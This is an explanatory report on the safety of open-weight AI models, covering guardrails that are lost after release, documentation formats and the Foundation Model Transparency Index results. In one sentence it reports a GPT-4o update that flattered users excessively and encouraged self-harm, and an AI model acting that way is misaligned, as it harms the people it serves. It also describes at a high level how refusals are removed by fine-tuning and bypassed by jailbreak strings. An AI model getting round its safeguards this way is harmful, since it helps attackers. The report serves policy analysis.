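# Transparency and documentation as a response to safety concerns about open-weight AI models

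## Open weights, guardrails and documentation

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama 2, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM families. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, study it, modify it and share it, and the developer cannot take it back. Researchers and small companies value this freedom, but it worries people who study misuse, because most of the measures that stop a commercial chatbot from helping an attacker depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

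One proposed response is to require disclosure without restricting release. Developers of open and closed models would have the same duty to publish model descriptions, test results, summaries of training data and incident reports. Whether this would improve safety depends on what happens to a model's safeguards after someone downloads it, and on who reads the documents.

The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have gained on the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Hedlin adds that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Open-weight models also spread widely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk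 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from the hosting platform Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

### What a developer releases

A language model consists of code that lays out a network of simple calculations, and weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does with its input. During training, which is the expensive part, a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training the Llama 2 models at around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. Anyone who downloads finished weights avoids that cost, and the code for running them is easy to write.

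Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller dataset. A hospital can use it to teach a model clinical vocabulary, and someone else can use the same method to remove the model's refusals. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging, compression or distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs). *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that developers had by then shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen.

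*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient of release. It starts with models that nobody outside the company can access, such as Google DeepMind's Flamingo. Next come models available through web and programming interfaces, some of which allow fine-tuning on the developer's servers. These are followed by models released as weights alone (Llama 2) and finally by models released with weights, data and code (EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX). Three terms are enough for the policy dispute. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model has downloadable weights, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation.

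"Open source" is a less reliable label. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although the licence kept companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, criticised the label as misleading (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023).

Downloadable weights are a valuable form of transparency because outsiders can test the model itself instead of taking a company's word. But nobody can tell from the weights which data the developer used or who labelled it, so that information has to come from documentation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without some account of the data, even a good benchmark score is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the test questions during training.

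### Which guardrails survive a download

A guardrail is any measure for stopping harmful use. Some are built into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Others are part of the service through which people use the model, and include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, identity checks and account bans. Developers of leading closed models use both kinds. People who download the weights don't get the guardrails in the service.

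Filters are the easiest guardrails to remove. A developer can ship one alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. Seger and colleagues report that the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could be removed by deleting a single line of code. Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of safeguards for open-weight models because users can trivially disable them.

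A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor users or ban accounts itself, because it does not see what happens on other people's machines. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could still arrange some monitoring with commercial hosting services, which many people use to run open-weight models and whose operators know which models they serve, but someone with harmful plans can avoid such services. Vetting downloaders in advance has a poor record too. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and a week later the weights had leaked.

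Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model's weights are open. In April 2025 outside evaluation found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI does not have this option for gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model. A developer can stop distributing such a model, but existing copies keep working and circulating. Patches reach only the users who install them, and Seger and colleagues add that a person who exploits a flaw has good reason to keep the flawed version.

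An acceptable use policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, accompanies the weights if the licence includes it. Both sides of the debate agree that it does little to prevent crime. Kapoor and colleagues, who defend open release, describe such restrictions as "easy for malicious actors to ignore."

Refusals are trained into a model's weights, so they remain when the model is downloaded, but someone who works at removing them can do so. Seger and colleagues estimate that the knowledge from a graduate-level machine learning course is enough for fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals. However, *International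 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip a model of its safeguards, so refusals that an expert can remove may still deter impulsive or unskilled users.

Closed models also have weaknesses. Prompts known as jailbreaks get past their refusals, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which can also be used to get around refusals. But a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer can inspect the customer's dataset first and close the account afterwards. Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that switch off refusals, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

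The most durable guardrail so far is filtering a whole field of dangerous science out of the training data, because a later user then has to train the model in that field instead of merely unlocking existing knowledge. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering this broad can build lasting protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, does not. Tamper resistance is the amount of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before it fails. No safeguard withstands an unlimited amount, so the practical aim is to make removal difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who release weights take on a duty to build such defences, and concedes that the techniques are still at an early stage.

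In their review, Casper and colleagues report that data filtering has worked in some experiments and failed in others, including one on gpt-oss. They complain that researchers struggle to compare these experiments because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used to do so. More detailed model cards would help people who are trying to build better guardrails.

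### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and transparency reports

Datasheets predate the concern about open-weight misuse. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how the data was collected and cleaned, what uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. The questions are meant to make the creators reflect while they can still change course, and the answers are meant to help users choose suitable data and avoid "unintentional misuse." Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

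*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) does the same for trained models. It responds to findings that commercial systems, especially face recognition, failed far more often for some groups than for others, and that these errors were discovered only after people had been harmed. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper's sample card for a classifier of toxic comments rules out fully automated moderation as a use. Its intended readers range from software developers and organisations choosing a product to policymakers and people affected by a model's output.

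"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card should accompany a model only after a careful review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks. A card therefore cannot replace the decision about whether to release the model. Because a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", Mitchell and colleagues also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

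Meta introduced system cards in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), with a card for the ranking of posts on Instagram. Meta argued that a model card misses much of what a user encounters because one model can play different roles in different products. The companion paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), describes a system card as an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta wrote for both experts and lay people, and warned that too much detail could help attackers. OpenAI adopted system cards for its language models. Its *GPTV System Card* covers what the company learned from early users, its evaluations, the findings of red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) and the safeguards it added before launch.

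This format suits a closed product, because every customer gets the safeguards that the card describes, but it suits an open-weight model less well. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) treat safeguards as attributes of a whole system more than of a model, and that system includes the interface and moderation tools. A developer who releases weights can document the system it tested, but whoever downloads them may build a quite different one.

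Google began publishing transparency reports in 2010, counting government demands to remove content or hand over user data, and other internet companies followed. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, regularly publish something similar. Each report would cover a fixed list of 100 indicators about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. Outsiders would set the list, because social media companies that chose their own figures had tended to report what flattered them. Well-specified requirements can bring out embarrassing facts, as when the European Union's Digital Services Act required the platform X to report that it employed at most two content moderators with Dutch or Polish as a primary language, against more than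 2,000 for English. Still, the proposal treats transparency as "merely a mechanism" for reaching other goals.

All these formats are meant either to help well-meaning readers avoid choosing the wrong tool or to make companies behave better by exposing them to outside scrutiny. None was designed to prevent deliberate misuse.

### Document everything, or decide first?

Support for equal documentation duties comes mostly from people who defend open release, and it is spread over several texts. In a 2023 brief, Bommasani and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford and Princeton, object to rules that apply to all developers but burden open ones more. A law could make every developer liable for whatever users generate, but only closed developers can filter outputs and ban users. Mandatory watermarks would also be harder for open developers to enforce, since users can remove them by fine-tuning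 the model. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an AI Snake Oil blog post about the brief, members of the group warned that such rules would amount to a de facto ban on open models.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to disclosure, because a developer knows what data it used and which tests it ran, however it releases the model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that requiring developers to disclose training data may be beneficial in some cases, since those who publish it expose themselves to lawsuits that more secretive competitors avoid. Kapoor and colleagues ask open developers to state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to downstream developers, the people who adapt a model or build it into a product. The commentary in AI Frontiers is the most combative defence of openness in the group, and it also goes furthest on documentation.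 It says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release, shared findings and a documented release decision, but that restrictions on access should wait for confident evidence of harm.

Even under equal documentation requirements, open and closed developers will provide different amounts of information. Reporting incidents or patterns of use requires seeing how a model is used, and developers of open-weight models mostly cannot see this.

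Seger and colleagues accept that openness has done far more good than harm in software so far, but argue that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Their main reason is that publishing source code tends to favour defenders, because someone spots the bug, writes a fix and distributes it, whereas flaws in a large model take long to study, rarely have a simple fix, and persist in every copy whose owner ignores the update. Testing a model with its safeguards in place is also a poor guide to what users will have once they have fine-tuned it. The paper therefore calls for risk assessments that cover modified versions, alternatives to open release such as staged release or controlled access for researchers, and governments willing to enforce these measures through licensing, liability or fines.

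Later work keeps the core of that argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every step a developer takes before release matters more because the release can't be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would reserve the heaviest testing, with a third-party audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

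Defenders and critics of open weights disagree less than they did in 2023. Bommasani and two of his co-authors on the Stanford brief signed the review by Casper and colleagues alongside Seger, and both sides now accept its account of lost guardrails. Hedlin accepts it too but still opposes an American ban, which he thinks would leave the field to less careful developers; he would instead spend public money on safer open-weight models. The two sides still disagree about whether to permit release by default when evidence is thin. Defenders would permit it until someone shows serious harm. Critics reply that evidence found after a release can inform the next one but cannot undo the first. That reply is strong when a model has a new dangerous ability, but weak when it only matches what people can already download.

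### Marginal risk

Marginal-risk analysis is meant to tell those two situations apart. It assesses the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, and work through two examples.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexualised images of real people without consent |
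|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, bug bounties, defenders' own scanning | Takedowns by platforms |
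| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Models tuned to depict a specific person, usable by non-experts, with documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | The same models help defenders | Models run on a phone or laptop, so containment is unrealistic; action against tailored models and distribution is possible |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in them | Models already released stay available for misuse |

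Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first example and considerable in the second. They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of open-model misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their view, these studies did not show on their own that open models had added risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

The method has held up better than some of the results. The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on a lack of known cases and on defenders staying ahead. Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, so that assessment needs to be redone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes more generally that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm will follow, because users continue to fine-tune the model. The choice of baseline also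 matters, because a developer who compares each model with the last open release can find a small increase in risk every time while the total risk keeps growing.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge further limits of their framework. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether a model should be released, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has yet imagined. It also depends on facts that often only the developer has, such as what the model can do once its refusals are removed, which worst-case testing measures. Unless the developer documents these facts, outsiders cannot complete the fourth step.

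### Whose decision changes?

Documentation doesn't alter a model's weights, so it lowers risk only if writing or reading it changes someone's decisions. A developer that must report what its model does after hostile fine-tuning may filter its data, delay the release or cancel it. This works only if the requirement takes effect before the weights go online, because releasing them is the most consequential decision.

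Downstream developers can choose another model or add a missing filter if the documentation discloses that it is missing. Outside testers can repeat the reported evaluations, and open weights let them do so on the actual model, which makes false claims riskier. Defenders such as security teams, online platforms and companies that sell synthetic DNA can patch, moderate or screen customers in time only if they get specific warning of what attackers are about to have. Regulators can demand missing tests, impose penalties or, where the law allows it, hold up a release.

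That list does not include people who want to misuse the model. They can download the weights without opening the model card, and the card does not slow the fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. A detailed card might even point them to weak spots, as Meta feared. Documentation affects them only indirectly, when it leads the people on the list to make the available model less dangerous or protect potential targets better. Anyone proposing a disclosure rule as a safety measure for open-weight models therefore has to explain who will read the document, what those readers can do with it, and whether someone intent on misuse can ignore it.

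## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of open and closed models on the same 100 questions. Companies take part voluntarily, but the index otherwise resembles a rule requiring the same documentation from both groups, so its results show how differently they answer and which questions make sense for only one of them. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT runs the index. Several members, including Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, also wrote the defences of open release and the proposal for transparency reports described above.

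### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The indicators fall into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour, computing, energy and money. The 30 model indicators cover its architecture, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model and for what, how the developer monitors it, and which uses it forbids. Because the indicators are weighted equally, disclosing how much water the training consumed counts as much as publishing a risk evaluation.

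There are no half points. DeepSeek had stated that it trained the base model behind its R1 model on web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* still gives it 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index.)

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports that answered every indicator. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, team members compiled the answers from public documents with the help of an AI agent that searched the companies' websites. On average, the agent found information that team members had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. People checked the agent's findings and decided all the scores. Two team members scored each answer independently, agreed 89%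 of the time, and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then received its provisional scores and had a week to send a first reply, which often led to long exchanges. The companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports average 54 points and the other six average 25, although companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

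### Three editions

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In the first edition, the team looked only for information that was already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators, but companies submitted reports, each disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

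The drop in 2025 is also hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. The team left only 9 unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and created the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many of the new versions are stricter. A developer could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. An evaluation now counts as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to get. Most questions about data sources now cover only the five largest sources, and a developer that lacks the information can often earn the point by saying so.

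The mean also fell because DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index in 2025 with an average score of 21.5. Without them, the mean would have been 49. But part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI, for example, stopped naming its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points.

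Wan and colleagues republished the 2025 results in a journal in 2026, but a web search in early December 2026 found no new edition of the index.

### Are open developers more open?

The following ranking combines the scores in the paper with the final scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index classifies each company only by its flagship model, so Mistral, whose flagship is Medium 3, counts as closed even though it has released other models openly.

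| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Who wrote the first report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | open | company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | closed | company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | open | company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | closed | index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | closed | company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | closed | company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | closed | company | 35 |
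| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | open | index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | open | company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | open | index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | closed | index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | closed | index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | closed | index team | 14 |

The five open developers average 50.0 points and the eight closed developers average 34.9. Wan and colleagues report that the open group scores higher in all three domains, with the largest lead in the upstream domain.

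Some of this lead comes from releasing the weights. One indicator is whether the weights are public, and a developer that wants others to run its model has to reveal the architecture. On the four indicators covering basic properties, detailed architecture, parent models and running speed, the open developers average 3.2 points and the closed ones 0.5.

The rest of the lead depends heavily on a few companies.

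| Companies compared | Open average | Closed average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 |
| Without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | 3.9 |
| Without IBM and Writer | 38.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 29.7 | 29.6 | 0.1 |

Removing only IBM is a harsh test for the open group, because the closed group keeps its top scorer, Writer. If Writer is also removed, the open developers regain a 9-point lead, almost entirely because of AI21 Labs. However, the median score is lower for the open group (32) than for the closed group (37). These figures cover too few companies to support a general claim that releasing weights makes a developer more transparent.

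The type of customer a company sells to predicts its score better than its release strategy does. Wan and colleagues classify four companies, the three leaders and Amazon, as selling mainly to other businesses. These four average 68 points, against 29 for the other nine. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of the model's risks and wants to know what it is getting. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* supports this explanation. In it, Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for Granite, describes IBM's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made."

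DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known than IBM's, average only 30 points. Meta is the clearest case because the index has scored it for an open-weight model in every edition. It came first in 2023 with 54 points and rose to 60 in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 31, when it still released its model's weights openly but put out Llama 4 without a technical report.

Few of the companies in the index come close to releasing a fully open model. Only IBM earned the point for publishing code to train and run its model, and even IBM keeps some of its training data private. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profit groups such as EleutherAI.

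The best-known open developers are weakest on the indicators closest to safety. On the ten indicators that cover risks and the measures taken against them, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 7 points, while DeepSeek earned 2, Meta 1 and Alibaba none. People can download the models of these last three companies and remove their refusals.

### Questions that assume control over use

Several downstream indicators are based on the assumption that a developer can observe and control how people use its model, but an open developer can do this only on services it runs itself.

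The indicators on usage data show the problem best. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM's answers and the scorers' reasons. Three indicators cover the channels through which the developer receives usage data, the number of queries that arrive through each, and what people use the model for. IBM answered all three by saying it has no such data, and received all three points because, in the scorers' words, "Disclosure about no usage data suffices." It earned two more points by stating that it does not know how outside products use Granite or how many people use its own products that contain the model.

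IBM would still lead with a score of 90 without these five points, but they distort comparisons on the topic of use. IBM has 4 of the 5 points for usage data (the fourth is for a policy on keeping and deleting data). Anthropic, which has published an analysis of a million conversations with its model, has 3. A closed developer has to reveal commercially sensitive figures to earn points that an open developer can get by saying it has none. The rule is fair to the open developer, but a point earned this way means the developer is not monitoring use, which matters to someone worried about misuse.

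IBM's answer also combines two reasons for not having usage data. It cannot observe copies of Granite that people download from Hugging Face, and its terms of service forbid it to look at usage on watsonx, its own hosting service. Only the first reason follows from releasing weights, since a closed developer could also promise customers not to look. Writer, which is closed, earned all 5 points for usage data partly by explaining that it lacks information from the businesses that deploy its models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned none, although they could at least have stated what they do not know about downloaded copies.

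The scorers did not accept this excuse in every case. IBM said it could not name the five largest business users of Granite because it had no usage data. The scorers gave it 0, noting that it could rank its customers by revenue. They also gave it 0 for statistics by country. A legal duty modelled on the index would need a similar test to separate information a developer cannot have from information it has not tried to collect.

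Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. One indicator covers whether the developer discloses incidents of misuse, but a company can earn the point with a procedure alone, without reporting any incidents. IBM's procedure, which covers openly released Granite models, relies on outsiders to report incidents. Staff try to respond within 48 hours, executives decide whether the harm was serious enough to count, and IBM may then publish something. A closed developer with the same procedure could also search its own logs, but IBM has to wait until somebody notices the harm, traces it to Granite and reports it.

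The index's indicators on use policies cover how a developer enforces its rules and how often. In 2024, OpenAI reported using automated classifiers and human reviewers, followed by warnings, suspensions and bans. A developer cannot use any of these measures against someone running a downloaded model. Only Anthropic earned all five points on use policies in 2025, including the one for enforcement statistics. IBM's rules for its Granite model depend on how people obtain it. Customers on watsonx agree not to use Granite for mass surveillance or to generate malware, among other things. People who download Granite receive it under the Apache 2.0 licence, and IBM places no restrictions on its behaviour but provides a guide that discourages some uses. The scorers gave IBM one point for describing both arrangements, under the indicator on permitted and prohibited model behaviour.

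The indicator about preventing theft of a model's weights is the oddest fit for open-weight models. IBM earned that point too, by explaining that it controls access to the weights until release, after which anyone can download them.

External access to training data is different because a developer controls its data however it releases the model. IBM does not distribute its training data to the public. It earned the point by naming two groups that had access to the data, the staff of its subsidiary Red Hat and the auditing firm Schellman, which needed it for a certification. A company that put its entire dataset online would disclose far more but earn the same point. An auditor can check a developer's claims under contract, but only a public dataset lets any researcher search it for dangerous or illegal material. None of the other four open developers earned the point.

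### A high score is not evidence of low risk

Developers earn points on the index for disclosing information, even if that information is alarming. For example, the index team gave companies a sample answer that would earn the point for risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer would delay or block a release. In this answer, an imaginary developer reports that its current models could help a skilled practitioner make biological weapons faster.

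IBM's answer is reassuring but not very informative about deliberate misuse. IBM withholds any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, its own set of hostile prompts, and the Granite model it reported on scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in every category. The seven categories include deception, violence and leaks of personal information, but none is specifically for biological weapons or cyberattacks. IBM also tests the model only with its refusals in place.

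The indicator closest to this concern calls for risk scores from before and after the developer adds safeguards. Wan and colleagues list IBM as one of three companies that disclose how well their safeguards work, but IBM says in the Stanford CRFM document that it does not measure risk before adding safeguards because the untuned model is unsuitable for the usual benchmarks. The scorers accepted this explanation and gave IBM the point. Even a true before-and-after comparison would not amount to worst-case testing, which none of the 100 indicators specifically requires.

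Granite may well be a low-risk model. The version for which IBM reported these results has only 8 billion parameters and probably adds little to what people can already download. But this argument comes from marginal-risk analysis and would be just as strong if IBM had scored 15 on the index.

Scorecards that grade safety practices measure something different from the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing overall grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. On the transparency index, DeepSeek ranks eighth of thirteen, ahead of Meta.

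### Evaluations that outsiders cannot check

The index shows that readers can repeat few of the evaluations that companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies publish tests of their model's capabilities (Midjourney is the exception), but only IBM and AI21 Labs provide the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM made its risk tests reproducible, and no company made its safeguard tests reproducible.

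DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release open-weight models without giving outsiders the means to repeat the companies' tests. Outsiders can run their own tests, but if a developer withholds its prompts and scoring code, a different result may only mean that the outsiders tested the model differently.

No company adequately discloses train-test overlap, the share of a benchmark's questions that also appear in the training data. To earn the index's point for this, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test it publishes and explain its method. IBM had not measured the overlap for Granite 3 and said that it would for Granite 4. Outsiders cannot easily measure it themselves, even when they have the weights, because they need the training data to search for the test questions. The omission affects safety decisions as well as marketing, because anyone judging whether a new open model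 is really better than its predecessors at hacking or biology needs to know whether it memorised the test questions.

### Why measure transparency at all?

Wan and colleagues value transparency as a means to better corporate governance, less harm to society and more competition, but they do not present the index as a measure of safety. They argue that repeated measurement reveals trends and gives policymakers evidence of what companies will not disclose unless forced. They also want to influence the companies. When the first edition appeared, Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparison with competitors would motivate developers to improve.

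The index apparently led some companies to disclose more. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even though the questions had become harder, and IBM's rose from 64 to 95 in a year. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their model weights found that 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now disclose how they secure their weights, some of them because the index team asked.

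Most of the larger companies have responded less. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that they want to avoid an embarrassing result but see little to gain from a very good one. Google declined to disclose its training compute, arguing that the figures, combined with details of the architecture and data, could help competitors and "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. This objection is weaker for an open developer, which has already published the finished model.

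The index probably benefits business customers and lawmakers most, because customers can choose another supplier and lawmakers can turn a neglected indicator into a legal requirement. Wan and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to improve disclosure of training data in this way. Someone who downloads Granite to misuse it doesn't need any of the information behind IBM's 95 points.

Developers can also decline to take part in a voluntary index. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30% did. Zhipu AI did not reply.

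## Model cards of the 500 most downloaded open models

The transparency index covers 13 companies, but anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face. A README file on the model's page serves as its model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. They argue that a card cannot govern what happens to an open-weight model after release unless the developer combines it with an acceptable use policy and a licence written for models.

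### What the survey found

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in twelve categories, based on a risk framework for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Words about information security appeared in the documentation of 288 models, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. The results depended mostly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts.

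However, download counts are a noisy measure of popularity. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, point out that automated software inflates the figures for older models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model during routine testing, though hardly anyone uses it. The survey includes Meta's OPT models.

A larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), did find a link between popularity and documentation. Among the 66,909 models it compared, the top tenth by downloads had cards with a median length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. This is compatible with the survey's results, because the survey compared only very popular models and counted safety words instead of length. The popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software,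 which help people run a model but don't necessarily describe its risks.

### What counting keywords cannot show

The keyword list includes many ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and the chemical-to-nuclear category, so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities is counted in both. This probably helps explain why these two categories rank highest. "Environment" counts as a mention of environmental impact, and "synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, although on a model card it usually describes training data.

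Chae and colleagues do not define "safety-specific fields" separately from the keyword search, so the 75.2% may include cards that don't discuss safety at all. The count can also miss developers who publish their safety tests in a separate report. Even when a keyword does refer to safety, the developer may not have tested anything. A card with the sentence "We did not evaluate cyber misuse" could be counted along with one that has a page of results on cyber misuse.

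Documentation looks less complete when specific fields are checked. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to generate machine-readable inventories, called AI bills of materials, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The inventories always had the basic structure, but the fields for limitations and responsible use were often empty. The tool may have missed some information that developers wrote in ordinary prose.

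### Vague warnings and hidden ancestry

Chae and colleagues make two main complaints about the cards' content. One is that safety sections rely on general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model, what went wrong or under what conditions it stopped refusing. A company building a homework helper cannot tell from such a warning whether a pupil could get around the refusals by asking the model to play a villain.

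The other complaint is that developers often do not disclose which other models influenced theirs. A developer can train a model on text generated by another model, distil a larger model into it, or have another model grade its answers during training. The new model may then inherit the other model's refusal patterns and blind spots, even though the developer copied no weights. Downstream developers who don't know about this influence cannot look up the other model's known faults.

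The survey does not measure how common either problem is. Longpre and colleagues provide related evidence on training data, which would include any text written by other models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Why a use policy binds hardly anyone

Most of the 106 models with an acceptable use policy include it in a custom licence, such as the Llama licence or one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which forbid certain uses. Google's Gemma models have a separate policy that their cards mention. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Including the Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, would raise the share with a policy to about 40%.

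Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, cover 61.4% of the 500 models. They let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for any purpose, as long as redistributors keep the licence text and notices. A developer who also publishes a list of forbidden uses is therefore contradicting the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights and its complete list of conditions for redistribution rule out further limits on use.

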